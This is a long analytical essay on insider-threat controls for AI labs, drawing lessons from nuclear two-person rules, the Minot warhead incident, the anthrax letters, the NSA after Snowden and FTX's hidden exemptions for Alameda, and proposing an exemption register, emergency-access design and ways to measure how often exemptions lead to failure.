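The 1990 figure does not support his other inference, that at least 1,900 unstable people were still in the nuclear forces at any one time. The 1,900 were people the military had found and removed over a year, some of them for poor motivation, and the figure does not include those it had missed. The removals also don't show how many people would ever have misused a weapon, which is probably a tiny fraction. They do show that people who pass an initial check often become unsuitable later, or were unsuitable all along. A lab that vets its engineers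 only when it hires them should expect the same.

The programme depended on colleagues to report warning signs. At the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, 1,024 certified people handled about 1,700 nuclear weapons. In January 1989 a certified 18-year-old Marine there shot himself in a guard tower. For weeks he had talked of killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who had died in Vietnam. A report would have led to his removal, but none reached the officials in charge. A year later, by the official account, a missile technician shot dead two crewmates and a shop assistant before killing himself. Acquaintances knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

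Neither man misused a nuclear weapon, so the other safeguards may have been adequate. But the reporting failed even though the warning signs were about as obvious as they could be.

People have ordinary reasons for not reporting a colleague. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, he had openly defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors. Bunn and Sagan describe why none of them acted: removing an officer took a great deal of work, the army was short of psychiatrists like him, some feared appearing to discriminate against a Muslim, and he was about to move to another base, where others would have to deal with him. His written evaluations were all positive. When an FBI-led task force looked into his emails to a suspected terrorist, it read the evaluations and investigated no further.

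Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97 per cent had already worried a supervisor or colleague. Because the study began with people who had attacked, it doesn't show how many of those who worry their colleagues go on to sabotage anything. Presumably many never do. The finding supports making reports easy to submit and keeping the first consequences mild, so that a worried colleague does not have to choose between staying silent and ending someone's career.

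The person who receives the reports also needs some independence. In the programme that Abrams studied, the line commander made the final decision on whether somebody was reliable and had to replace anyone judged unreliable. Some understaffed commanders used unstable people for short-term duties.

### The chance that both people fail

Suppose each person has a probability *p* of trying to do something seriously harmful with their access in a given year. If two people act independently, the chance that both try is *p*². For *p* = 0.001 that is one in a million, and a designer might reasonably decide that requiring two people is enough.

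People who work together are rarely independent. Let *b* be the share of one person's failures that come from a cause which also defeats the other. The chance that both fail is then

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

The first term is the probability that a common cause makes both people fail, and the second is the probability that they both fail separately. With *p* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. The total is about 1 in 10,000, so the pair is a tenth as likely to fail as one person, but a hundred times as likely to fail as the independent calculation suggests. Adding a third person exposed to the same common cause would hardly change the result, because the first term would stay the same, while halving *b* would nearly halve the result.

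In 2004 robbers defeated a two-person control at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland by putting the same pressure on both people. The bank's vault opened only when two managers worked together, so the gang took members of both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him. If both men were honest and acted out of fear, stricter vetting would not have prevented the robbery.

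A shared grievance can have the same effect. In 1984, two Sikh bodyguards assassinated Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, who had recently sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. One was a long-standing favourite of hers, and the other had recently joined her guard.

Nobody has measured *b* for weapons custodians or AI engineers. The nearest figure in Bunn and Sagan is that conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database. This does not measure *b*, because it counts only crimes that happened, many of them in places where one person could act alone. It does show that conspiracies are common enough to plan for. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, and none thought the same of several insiders working together.

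The calculation so far assumes that an honest second person always notices. Let *r* be the share of requests that the approver accepts without looking. Leaving out the tiny chance of two separate betrayals, the yearly chance that a harmful request succeeds is about

*p*(*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*)

| Requests approved without looking | Yearly chance of success, with *p* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
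| 20% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,100 |
| No second person at all | 1 in 1,000 |

At 90 per cent, the second approver adds almost no protection. For the fifty engineers in the earlier example, the yearly chance that somebody succeeds is about 5 per cent with no second approver, about 2.7 per cent with one who looks at half the requests, and about 0.5 per cent with an attentive one.

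Even these figures are optimistic if an engineer can pass off a refused request as a mistake and submit it again without consequences. If the approver grants 20 per cent of requests at random without checking them, an engineer who tries five times has about a two in three chance of having at least one granted. Somebody other than the approver should therefore see the refused requests as well as the granted ones.

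A designer can measure *r*, unlike *p* and *b*, for example by inserting harmless test requests that any attentive approver would refuse and counting how many go through. The approvers must not know when a test is coming. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the security contractor received up to three weeks' warning of what mock attackers would target. It swapped in its best guards and earned $2.2 million in bonuses for "outstanding" scores, until inspectors discovered the cheating.

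### Why a third or fourth person may not help

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the usual proposal for protecting American nuclear sites was to add guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make a site less secure for three reasons. More guards mean a greater chance that one is working for the attackers, and that one insider could undermine the whole force, a common-cause failure. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to do the job. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

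His illustration shows how quickly shirking can cancel the benefit of extra guards. One guard working alone has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If the guards then succeed or fail independently, two have an 84 per cent chance of stopping the attack, compared with 94 per cent if neither shirked. Three do no better than two, four have a 76 per cent chance, and six have none because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

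Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends on how the model treats shirking. If each extra guard instead cuts everyone's effectiveness to 85 per cent of its previous level, the force improves with each addition up to about five guards, when its chance of success is 92 per cent, and then declines only slowly. He thought this version more plausible, since many facilities use large guard forces and presumably would not if individual effort fell to zero with six guards. A larger force can also do things that a small one cannot, such as applying the two-person rule to the guards themselves. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule.

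Bunn mainly objected that nobody had published data on how strong any of these effects were. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for common causes and shirking, but not overcompensation, as reasons why adding guards could backfire. A simulation can test whether an argument is consistent but cannot supply the data Bunn wanted. At a 2017 panel published as CISAC's *Insider Threats*, Sagan recalled that the exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was.

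Bunn's objection holds for large guard forces, where the right number of guards is an open question. Sagan's warning fits approvals better. If a request needs approval from any three of two hundred people, none of them is clearly responsible for reading it, as a single named approver would be. For more protection than one approver provides, a different kind of check, such as a coded lock, would be better than another signature.

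### Minot, 2007

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber that was due to carry them to Barksdale in Louisiana for retirement. None of the missiles should have had nuclear warheads, but six did. The aircraft stood overnight at Minot without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale the next day and waited there for hours. The warheads had been missing for about 36 hours, without anyone knowing, when a ground crew at Barksdale noticed them.

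Several people could have stopped it. The crews that took the missiles out of storage, towed them and attached them to the aircraft should each have examined them first. Before take-off, the bomber's navigator inspected only the six missiles under one wing, which carried dummy warheads. Air Force investigators concluded that discipline in handling nuclear weapons had eroded at the base. The Air Force relieved several commanders and decertified dozens of airmen for nuclear work.

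The failure didn't require anyone to be disloyal, so better background checks would not have prevented it. The crews all believed the missiles were harmless, and each could assume that whoever handled them earlier had checked. That shared belief was the common cause that brought *r* close to one at every step. A designer who treated the four checks as independent and multiplied their small failure rates would have concluded that the flight was practically impossible.

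Frequent false alarms can also make guards inattentive. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 to a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms, but Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking. The cameras that would have let them check from a distance had been broken for months. An approver who receives two hundred routine requests a day can tire of checking them in much the same way.

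### Bruce Ivins and the dispute over vetting scientists

In autumn 2001 somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. At least 22 people contracted the disease and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the army's main laboratory for biological defence, who had spent much of his career on anthrax vaccines. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Academies review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

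Bunn and Sagan accept the FBI's conclusion as the best available. They think Ivins probably did not mean to kill anyone, but wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in his own work. Screening for loyalty or terrorist links would have missed him, since he had no sympathy for terrorists and no contact with them.

Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters drew attention to the many hours Bruce Ivins had spent alone in his laboratory at night in the weeks before the mailings. A two-person rule would have ended the solo work, but it might not have been enough to prevent misuse. Growing and concentrating anthrax was his job, so a colleague at the next bench could have watched him do it without seeing anything wrong. Spores are also much harder to account for than warheads, because a scientist can take a small sample, grow more elsewhere and leave the original apparently untouched. Model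 weights are closer to spores in this respect, since copying them leaves the original in place.

The case led to proposals for a national reliability programme covering every scientist who works with the most dangerous pathogens. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against one. It found little evidence that such programmes could identify people who would later misuse a pathogen, and feared that the intrusion and paperwork would drive good scientists out of the field. It preferred to strengthen existing federal background checks and build a culture in which scientists took responsibility for one another's conduct.

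A simple calculation supports the board's first point. Suppose that one scientist in 10,000 is dangerous, and that an assessment catches 90 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. That is probably more accurate than any real psychological test. Screening 10,000 scientists would still flag about 500 harmless people, with a 90 per cent chance of catching the dangerous one.

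The reply is that a reliability programme has to identify staff who are too ill, angry or reckless to work unsupervised with something that could kill thousands, and it can do that without predicting who will commit a crime. In 2011 a panel that had reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records under a court's authority concluded that his history should have disqualified him from access. His employer had never assembled that history. The board's preferred alternative also relied on colleagues to speak up, and that part of the nuclear programme failed at Bangor.

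The government adopted a narrower version. In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to single out the most dangerous pathogens. Since 2013 each laboratory that holds them has had to run its own scheme for assessing people's suitability, both before granting them access and afterwards.

This seems the better answer, though the board was right about the drawback. The nuclear forces removed about 4 per cent of their people a year, nearly all of whom would probably never have harmed anyone. They could do this because the military can reassign a missile technician and train another. That is harder for a laboratory with six anthrax specialists, or for an AI lab with a handful of people who understand its training cluster. Temporary suspension on full pay, with an independent person deciding when it ends, would make it less painful to act on a doubt about someone. Giving fewer people access would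 also mean that fewer have to live under this kind of scrutiny.

### The NSA after Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contractor who worked as a systems administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. In 2013 he gave journalists a large number of the agency's secret documents. Administrators need broad access to keep computers running, and Snowden could copy files without anyone else's approval.

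That June the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for such work, a sensible limit on what a single administrator could do. In August he said that the agency would also cut its systems administrators by about 90 per cent, which was sensible too because it would reduce the number of people who might misuse their access.

The Defense Department's inspector general examined the results in 2016 and found that the NSA had introduced some of the controls it had promised, but had not consistently locked its server racks or effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. The agency could not show how many people had such access originally, because it no longer had the spreadsheet containing the count. Two years later, the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access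 controls at its data centres and equipment rooms.

The NSA had money, expertise and the attention of Congress after a recent disaster, yet five years later it had still not fully implemented its two-person rule. An AI lab's announcement that it requires two people for sensitive access is therefore weak evidence that it does so in practice. A reviewer should ask for the current list of people with privileged access, then pick a few recent uses of that access and find out who the second person was and what they looked at.

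## Recording, granting and ending exemptions

Picking a few recent uses of privileged access and asking who the second person was tests a control only on the people it covers. An account that the control has always skipped has no approvals to pick from. A lab therefore needs an exemption register, a single list of every person, account and stream of traffic that some control does not apply to, with the terms of each exemption. A lab starting a register probably has unrecorded exemptions already, so it first has to search for them.

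### Finding the exemptions that already exist

For each control, the reviewer compares the people and traffic that the policy covers with those in the control's log. The reviewer has to identify the covered people and traffic from another source, such as payroll, billing or network records, because traffic that skips a control is usually missing from its log.

Suppose the billing system counts 10 million requests to a model on Tuesday, but the blocking classifier's log contains only 9.4 million. The reviewer sorts the missing 600,000 by account. Some may be late entries, and some may come from a test server that runs only a harmless model. Any other missing requests were exempt in practice, even if nobody granted an exemption. This comparison would probably have exposed the setting that kept Anthropic's classifiers off its contractor platforms, because the totals would have differed even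 if nobody had recognised the setting as an exemption.

The reviewer then reads the configuration, meaning the settings and code that determine what the system does. A policy may apply a limit to every account while one line of code exempts a named account from the check. The reviewer should search for lists of accounts to let through, settings with names like "skip" or "bypass", account names written directly into the code, and very high limits. A borrowing limit of $65 billion may look like a control when listed in a spreadsheet, but it will never block a borrower. Someone outside the team that wrote the code should read the configuration.

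Reviewers should treat a missing log as a finding. It may mean that nothing happened, that logging was off, or that somebody deleted the entries. To test whether logging works, the reviewer can send a harmless request from the account and look for the entry. If none appears, the reviewer lists the account in the register as exempt from logging until its owner shows that its activity is logged. The test should include the accounts of executives, automated services and AI agents.

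### FTX and Alameda Research

Alameda Research, a hedge fund, had the $65 billion limit as a customer of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran from its launch in May 2019 until it collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried owned 90 per cent of Alameda, and Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, owned the rest.

FTX let customers trade with borrowed assets if they posted collateral. When a customer's collateral fell too low, the software automatically sold the customer's positions to keep the losses from reaching everybody else. In a complaint against Wang and Caroline Ellison, who became Alameda's co-chief executive in 2021, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) alleged that only Alameda could hold a negative balance, draw on an unofficial line of credit and avoid automatic liquidation. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, alleged in its *Amended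 Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) that the software also executed Alameda's orders without first checking whether Alameda had the assets for them.

| Rule for other customers | Alameda's exemption |
|---|---|
| An account could not go below zero | Its account could, without any collateral |
| Customers borrowed against collateral | It had a credit line that eventually reached about $65 billion |
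| The software sold positions when collateral ran short | The software never sold Alameda's |
| The software checked for sufficient assets before each order | It skipped the check, so its orders also went through faster |

Bankman-Fried ordered the exemptions and his engineers wrote them. According to the SEC, he told Wang and others to write the code for negative balances in about August 2019, and in May 2020 to update it and exempt Alameda from liquidation. A report by FTX's new management, covered in The Block's *‘Hubris’, hot wallets and missing millions* (2023), put the start at 31 July 2019. Alameda reached its borrowing limit at least once, and the CFTC alleged that Bankman-Fried responded by having it raised to a level Alameda was unlikely ever to exceed.

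The exemption had some business justification. Alameda was FTX's main market maker, a trader that stands ready to buy or sell at any time so that customers can always trade. It sometimes sold customers tokens it did not yet own, and it exchanged one kind of digital dollar for another on FTX's behalf. An account that does this work may need to go below zero for a while. But nobody restricted the exemption to this work, and Alameda could withdraw what it borrowed and spend it elsewhere.

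The code also contained something resembling a compensating control. In August 2020 Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering, added an alert that would go off whenever the software would otherwise have liquidated Alameda, so that Alameda could move assets into the account. He told Wang, who replied that this was unlikely ever to happen, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) against Singh. Even a working alert would have left the decision with people who answered to Alameda's owner.

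Customer money also reached Alameda by a simpler route. FTX had no suitable bank accounts when it opened, so customers wired their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled, some in the name of its subsidiary North Dimension. FTX's ledger recorded the debt under "fiat@ftx.com" rather than Alameda's name. In 2022 staff separated out Alameda's share, more than $8 billion, and the software began charging interest on it. Bankman-Fried then had the debt moved to an account that paid no interest, which he later called "our Korean friend's account".

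The account that took on the debt also received the permission to go negative and the exemption from liquidation. A reviewer searching FTX's systems for Alameda's name could have missed that account, but a search for every account with those settings would have found it.

In spring 2022 cryptocurrency prices fell and Alameda's lenders demanded their money back. Bankman-Fried told Ellison to draw on the credit line, so FTX customers' money in effect repaid Alameda's lenders. When customers rushed to withdraw that November, more than $8 billion was missing.

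Only a few people at the two companies knew about the exemptions, including Bankman-Fried, Wang, Singh and Ellison. On 12 May 2022 Bankman-Fried told Congress that FTX's software was "safe, tested and conservative", and praised its automatic liquidation without mentioning that Alameda was exempt, according to the Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022). In August Ellison said in an interview that Alameda got no special treatment.

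Outside accountants had a better chance than the public of finding out. Prager Metis, an American accounting firm, audited FTX twice and approved its accounts in July 2021 and April 2022. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative Proceedings* (2026) against the lead auditor, Francis Decker, found that he and his team did not understand the business well enough to examine its dealings with Alameda, and never evaluated Alameda's ability to borrow almost without limit. Some of their working papers still contained open questions when FTX collapsed. Decker settled without admitting or denying the findings. People at the firm had raised concerns about taking FTX as a client, and the audit plan largely left Alameda out, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Prager Metis to Pay $1.95 Million to Settle SEC Charges*.

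FTX had no internal auditors, and its new management called board oversight "effectively non-existent", as quoted in Blockworks' *8 New Findings About FTX From Exchange’s New Management*.

Much of this account comes from regulators' complaints, which are allegations, but its core has held up in court. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all counts, the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). Ellison and Wang pleaded guilty to criminal charges. They and Singh also accepted final judgments in the SEC's civil cases without denying its allegations, according to the SEC's *Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang, and Nishad Singh* (2025). Smaller details, such as Wang's reply about the alert, come only from the complaints.

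An auditor could have asked FTX for a list of every account whose settings differed from the default without understanding cryptocurrency. FTX's executives might have falsified the list, so the auditor would have needed to watch someone run the query. But falsifying a list the auditor has requested is riskier than leaving out something nobody has asked about.

### The terms of a new exemption

Once a lab knows which exemptions it has, it can set terms for new ones, and any old exemption worth keeping should meet the same terms. Each entry needs a named owner, who answers for how people use the exemption. The owner must be a person rather than a team or a job title, because the people in a team or job can change.

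The recorded reason for an exemption has to be specific enough that someone unfamiliar with it could tell when it no longer applies. A reason such as "market making" would have covered anything Alameda did, while "to sell newly listed tokens before delivery, up to $5 million, settled the same day" would have ruled out repaying a lender.

The approver must not benefit from the exemption or report to anyone who does. Wang would have failed both tests because he owned a tenth of Alameda and worked under Bankman-Fried. At a lab, this rules out a research lead whose deadline depends on the exemption. Someone from security or legal could approve it instead, provided they understand the request well enough to judge whether to refuse it.

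An exemption's scope should be as narrow as the work allows, and should name the control, the account, the system and the permitted action. An exemption from one control should never carry an exemption from another, especially logging. A researcher who needs answers that the classifier would block can still do that work with logging on.

Software should enforce each exemption's expiry date. Ninety days is a reasonable default, but an exemption for a two-week project should last two weeks. Expiry dates also limit how many exemptions the reviewer must track. The number in force is roughly the number granted each month times the number of months each one lasts, so a lab that grants five a month for three months each will have about 15 at any time. If it grants them without an end date, it will have 180 after three years, and few people will remember what the early ones were for.

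The entry also needs to include a compensating control whose results go to someone other than the exemption holder. It should also list who will review the exemption's use and when. The reviewer should compare what the holder did with the stated reason, because confirming that the paperwork is in order is not enough.

### Five entries in a register

Suppose a reviewer at an invented lab opens the register on 1 December and finds five entries.

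| Exemption | Reason and approver | Expiry | Compensating control | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two named researchers use a model without its biology classifier, in one workspace | Testing a new classifier; approved by the head of security | 31 January | Full logging; a biologist from another team reads a weekly sample | Accept |
| 2. The infrastructure group (14 people) copies weights without a second approver | "Operational need"; approved by the group's manager | None | "Logs available" | Reject |
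| 3. A backup program copies encrypted weights to one storage site every night | Nobody is awake to approve; approved by the head of security | 28 February | An alert to the storage engineer if the destination changes | Reject for now |
| 4. Traffic from an old testing platform skips the classifier | Unknown; found by comparing logs | None | None | Reject |
| 5. The on-call engineer can restore the previous approved model alone | Waiting could prolong harm to users; approved by the head of safeguards | 31 May | An alert to security; review the next working day | Accept |

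The second entry fails on nearly every term. It covers a group, the reason would fit any request, and the manager who approved it belongs to the group. "Logs available" means only that somebody could read the logs, and nobody is assigned to do so.

The third entry is harder to fault because it has a sensible reason, an independent approver and an expiry date. But the storage engineer who receives the alert can also change the destination, and so could redirect the nightly copy to a private server and then dismiss the warning. Sending the alert to the security team would fix this, and the reviewer could accept the entry the same day.

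The reviewer rejects the fourth entry as an exemption but keeps it in the register, since deleting the line would leave the traffic unprotected and unrecorded. The lab should turn the classifier on and see who complains. If the platform might be used for something important, the lab can give its users a few days' notice first. Anyone who complains can become the owner and apply properly for an exemption.

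The first entry passes, but by its fourth renewal the researchers would be doing permanent work under a temporary permission. The lab should then either design a proper control for that work or stop it.

### Ending an exemption

Rejecting an entry in the exemption record does not withdraw the permission until somebody changes the system. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, permission should lapse on its expiry date unless somebody renews it. It should also lapse when its owner leaves or changes jobs, because the approver agreed to a particular person doing particular work.

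The lab then has to check that the exemption is gone. FTX's engineers had hard-coded Alameda's exemption from liquidation in several places, some of them redundant, so deleting one line might have left the exemption in place. The surest check is to try a harmless version of what the exemption used to allow and confirm that the control blocks it. The lab should also search for copies of the setting under other names, since FTX's "Korean account" had inherited both of Alameda's settings.

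Anyone who wants to renew an exemption should apply again and say how often they used it. If they never used it, the lab can let it lapse. If they used it every day, the ordinary rule probably doesn't fit their work and needs changing. Closed entries should stay in the register so that a later investigator can see who was exempt on a given date.

### Emergency access

People sometimes need emergency access before an application for an exemption can be approved. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need records that belong to another department, and an engineer may have to repair a system while the approval software is down.

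In a sound design, the user declares an emergency, types a reason and gets access at once. The system immediately alerts other people, records every action and ends the access after a short time, perhaps an hour. The next day, someone outside the user's team checks whether the recorded actions fit the stated reason. The log has to be stored where emergency access does not extend.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book by Google engineers, describes a programme at the company called Zero Touch Prod. Under it, a change to a live system has to go through automation, pass a software check first, or use an emergency mechanism that leaves an audit trail. The book recommends limiting the emergency mechanism to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitoring every use closely, and testing it regularly, since people will need it when other systems have already failed.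 Because this is Google's account of its own methods, it is better evidence of good design than of how well staff follow it.

Hospitals usually grant access to records by role, and many add an exception mechanism because patients' needs do not follow the expected pattern. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on such exceptions. They found that staff used the mechanisms too often and too widely for the accesses to count as exceptions. The finding comes from logs, so it doesn't depend on what staff say about their own behavior, but it doesn't show misuse. Most of the users were presumably treating patients whose records the ordinary rules had wrongly blocked.

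This can happen without anyone intending it. The first override saves a nurse ten minutes and has no bad consequences, so the nurse does it again and shows a colleague. Asking an administrator to correct the nurse's access role would take longer and mostly benefit other people. After a year, the ward's staff routinely use the override to open records, and an override made out of curiosity about a neighbour looks like all the others.

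By then the later review has stopped working too. A Norwegian university thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, simulated access to records in a fictional hospital system and concluded that a large hospital could not feasibly check every entry in the log of extended access, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job.

Suppose hospital staff use emergency access 10,000 times a month and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing every use would take 500 hours a month, or about three people working full time. If the hospital checks only 2 per cent, it has a 2 per cent chance of catching a single improper access and about a one in three chance of catching at least one of twenty. Sampling can therefore expose someone who snoops repeatedly, but it is nearly useless against someone who misuses emergency access only once.

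An engineer needs an exemption only once to copy a model's weights. Few emergencies at a lab require copying weights. In most, staff need to stop a model, restore an earlier version or cut off a user, and the lab can usually undo these actions if they turn out to be mistakes. A lab can therefore let on-call staff take these actions alone in an emergency and still require two people to copy weights, even at night. The main exception would be a failure that threatened to destroy the only copy of the weights, which a lab can prevent by keeping backups.

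Emergency access should also be rare enough for someone to review every use. If a team uses it more than a few times a month, or gives the same reason repeatedly, the reviewer should ask for a change in the team's ordinary permissions. The thesis similarly concluded that if hospitals based access on decisions about a patient's care instead of on staff roles, they would probably ease the auditing problem and save staff considerable time spent unblocking records.

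### Whether strict terms drive people around the rules

The main objection to these rules is that people who cannot get an exemption in time will bypass the controls. They may borrow a colleague's login, leave a session open for the next shift or move the work to an unmonitored machine. The lab then loses both the control and the record, and might have been safer granting a generous exemption that it had on record.

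The Norwegian logs support the premise, since they show staff bypassing ill-fitting rules on a large scale. But those staff used an official mechanism that recorded what they did. The logs can't show how many others shared passwords, or how many would have done so if the hospital had removed the mechanism.

Informality also has other causes, as FTX shows. Its staff requested or approved tens of millions of dollars of spending with emojis on Slack, an office messaging service, and sent company messages that deleted themselves, according to The Block. They had few strict rules to avoid. The objection depends on how many people would bypass a demanding procedure but follow an easier one, and neither case shows that.

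The objection is still plausible enough to affect the design, and the best response is probably to keep the terms but decide faster. A lab can write the terms for common requests in advance, such as those from researchers testing a classifier, so that the approver only has to check the name, the workspace and the dates. It can also publish how long applicants wait. If a decision typically takes two weeks, the lab should expect workarounds and attribute them to the delay before faulting staff.

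How much delay a lab should tolerate depends on what the exemption would allow. A lab might reasonably relax some terms to shorten a two-day wait for permission to use a model without its classifier. If the exemption would let someone copy weights without a second person, the lab should accept the delay and the complaints. In either case, the reviewer should track the number of applications. If applications fall while the work that needs exemptions continues, the reviewer should compare the traffic with the logs again.

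## How often exemptions lead to failure

Even a lab with a complete register of its exemptions can't say precisely how dangerous they are. No published study seems to have followed a set of exemptions from the day they were granted and counted how many ended badly. Researchers have mostly started with frauds, outages or data breaches and looked for something resembling an exemption among the causes. That method can't show how often exemptions lead to failure, because it leaves out the exemptions that caused no harm.

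### Three quantities that sound alike

Suppose a lab makes 100,000 changes to its live systems in a year, and exempt staff make 2,000 of them without the usual second approval. Fifty changes cause a serious failure, including ten made by exempt staff.

Exemptions were involved in 20 per cent of failures (10 of 50), and 0.5 per cent of exempt changes failed (10 of 2,000). Only 40 of the 98,000 ordinary changes failed, so exempt changes were about 12 times as likely to fail (a relative risk of 12). All three figures are correct for the same year, but an executive who hears "20 per cent" may conclude that one exemption in five leads to failure.

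An investigator can use the share of failures that involved exemptions to decide where to look after a failure. An approver deciding whether to grant an exemption needs the failure rate among exemptions. Someone deciding whether to abolish exemptions needs the relative risk, and needs to know whether the exemptions caused the difference in failure rates.

The failure rate depends on whether the lab counts exemptions or the changes made under them. If 40 exemptions covered 2,000 changes, and ten of those changes failed, all under four of the exemptions, then 10 per cent of exemptions led to a failure but only 0.5 per cent of exempt changes did.

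Most published figures give the share of failures that involved an exemption, because researchers can calculate it from records of failures alone. The failure rate and the relative risk also require a count of the exempt activity that went well, and few organisations keep one. Accounting comes closest to a full set of measurements, because researchers have estimated all three quantities for reported weaknesses in companies' financial controls.

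### Frauds in which somebody overrode a control

*Occupational Fraud 2026* is a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) of frauds that people committed against their own employers. Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked its examiners to describe the largest such case they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable, covering 143 countries and territories.

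The examiners named a lack of necessary controls as the victim organisation's main weakness in 33 per cent of cases. In 19 per cent, the main weakness was that somebody overrode existing controls, and in 18 per cent it was a lack of management review.

Someone who overrides a control sets aside a rule that still applies to them, whereas an exempt person was never subject to the rule. An examiner might have recorded Alameda's privileges at FTX as either an override by Bankman-Fried or a missing control. The share of frauds that involved an exemption could therefore be well below 19 per cent, or close to the 52 per cent that the two categories make up together. It could even be higher than 52 per cent, since the examiners named only the main weakness in each case.

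Overriding of controls was the main weakness in 19 or 20 per cent of frauds at each rank, whether committed by employees, by managers, or by owners and executives. Junior staff evidently find ways to override controls too, perhaps by borrowing a password or by relying on a supervisor who signs without reading. The damage, however, rises steeply with rank.

| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Dismissed afterwards |
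|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% |

Executives may cause larger losses partly because they control more money, but their frauds also last almost three times as long as those of employees, even though larger thefts should if anything be easier to notice. Dividing the median losses by the median durations gives about $21,000 a month for owners and executives and $6,000 for employees. On this rough calculation, longer duration and faster stealing each account for about a factor of three in the executives' larger losses.

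The survey's method probably exaggerates the executives' share of cases. Each examiner described only their largest case, and 29 per cent of them had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years. An examiner who had investigated twenty petty thefts and one large fraud by a finance director would have described only the finance director's fraud. The 16 per cent is therefore the executives' share of large detected frauds, and their share of all frauds could be quite different.

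### Companies that admit to undivided duties

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and disclose any material weakness, whether or not it has led to an error. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go uncorrected. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) found that 238 of 3,307 annual reports, or 7 per cent, disclosed at least one in the 2025 study year. The share was 4 per cent in 2021 and 9 per cent in 2024.

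KPMG groups a lack of separation of duties with poor design of controls, and this combined theme was among the five most common. Each of the five appeared at at least 20 per cent of the companies that disclosed weaknesses, so at least 48 companies, or about 1.5 per cent of all those filing, disclosed the combined theme. The upper limit is 7 per cent, the share that disclosed any weakness. The true share with undivided duties could be below this range, because some companies may have had only the design problem, or above it, because others may not have disclosed their weaknesses.

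Companies that disclose a weakness in their controls do not always fix it. Of the 740 companies that reported a material weakness between 2021 and 2025, 269 did so in more than one year, and nine did so in all five. According to Ideagen Audit Analytics' *Repeat adverse ICFR assessments*, the betting company Elys Game Technology filed 16 repeated adverse reports on its controls and cited segregation of duties in 15 of them.

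These counts are of companies exposed to a risk, most of which presumably never suffered a fraud. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, investigated how many did. They took auditors' opinions on company controls from 2004 to 2007 and looked for accounting frauds by top managers that came to light between 2005 and 2010. They counted a fraud if US authorities took action over it or the company settled a shareholder lawsuit about its accounts.

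Among matched companies, 2.49 per cent of those with a reported weakness later had a fraud revealed, against 0.92 per cent of those without, a relative risk of about 2.7. A separate regression showed a smaller increase of 1.24 percentage points, or 78 per cent of the average rate. The American Accounting Association (2017), in its announcement of the published version of the study, gave an increase of 80 or 90 per cent over companies in general. It also reported that auditors had flagged a material weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds, or 28 per cent.

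For weak financial controls, the share of failures is 28 per cent, the failure rate is about 2.5 per cent per company, and the relative risk is about two to three. Many companies with weak controls had not reported them, so the comparison group must have included some of them, which would make the measured relative risk too low.

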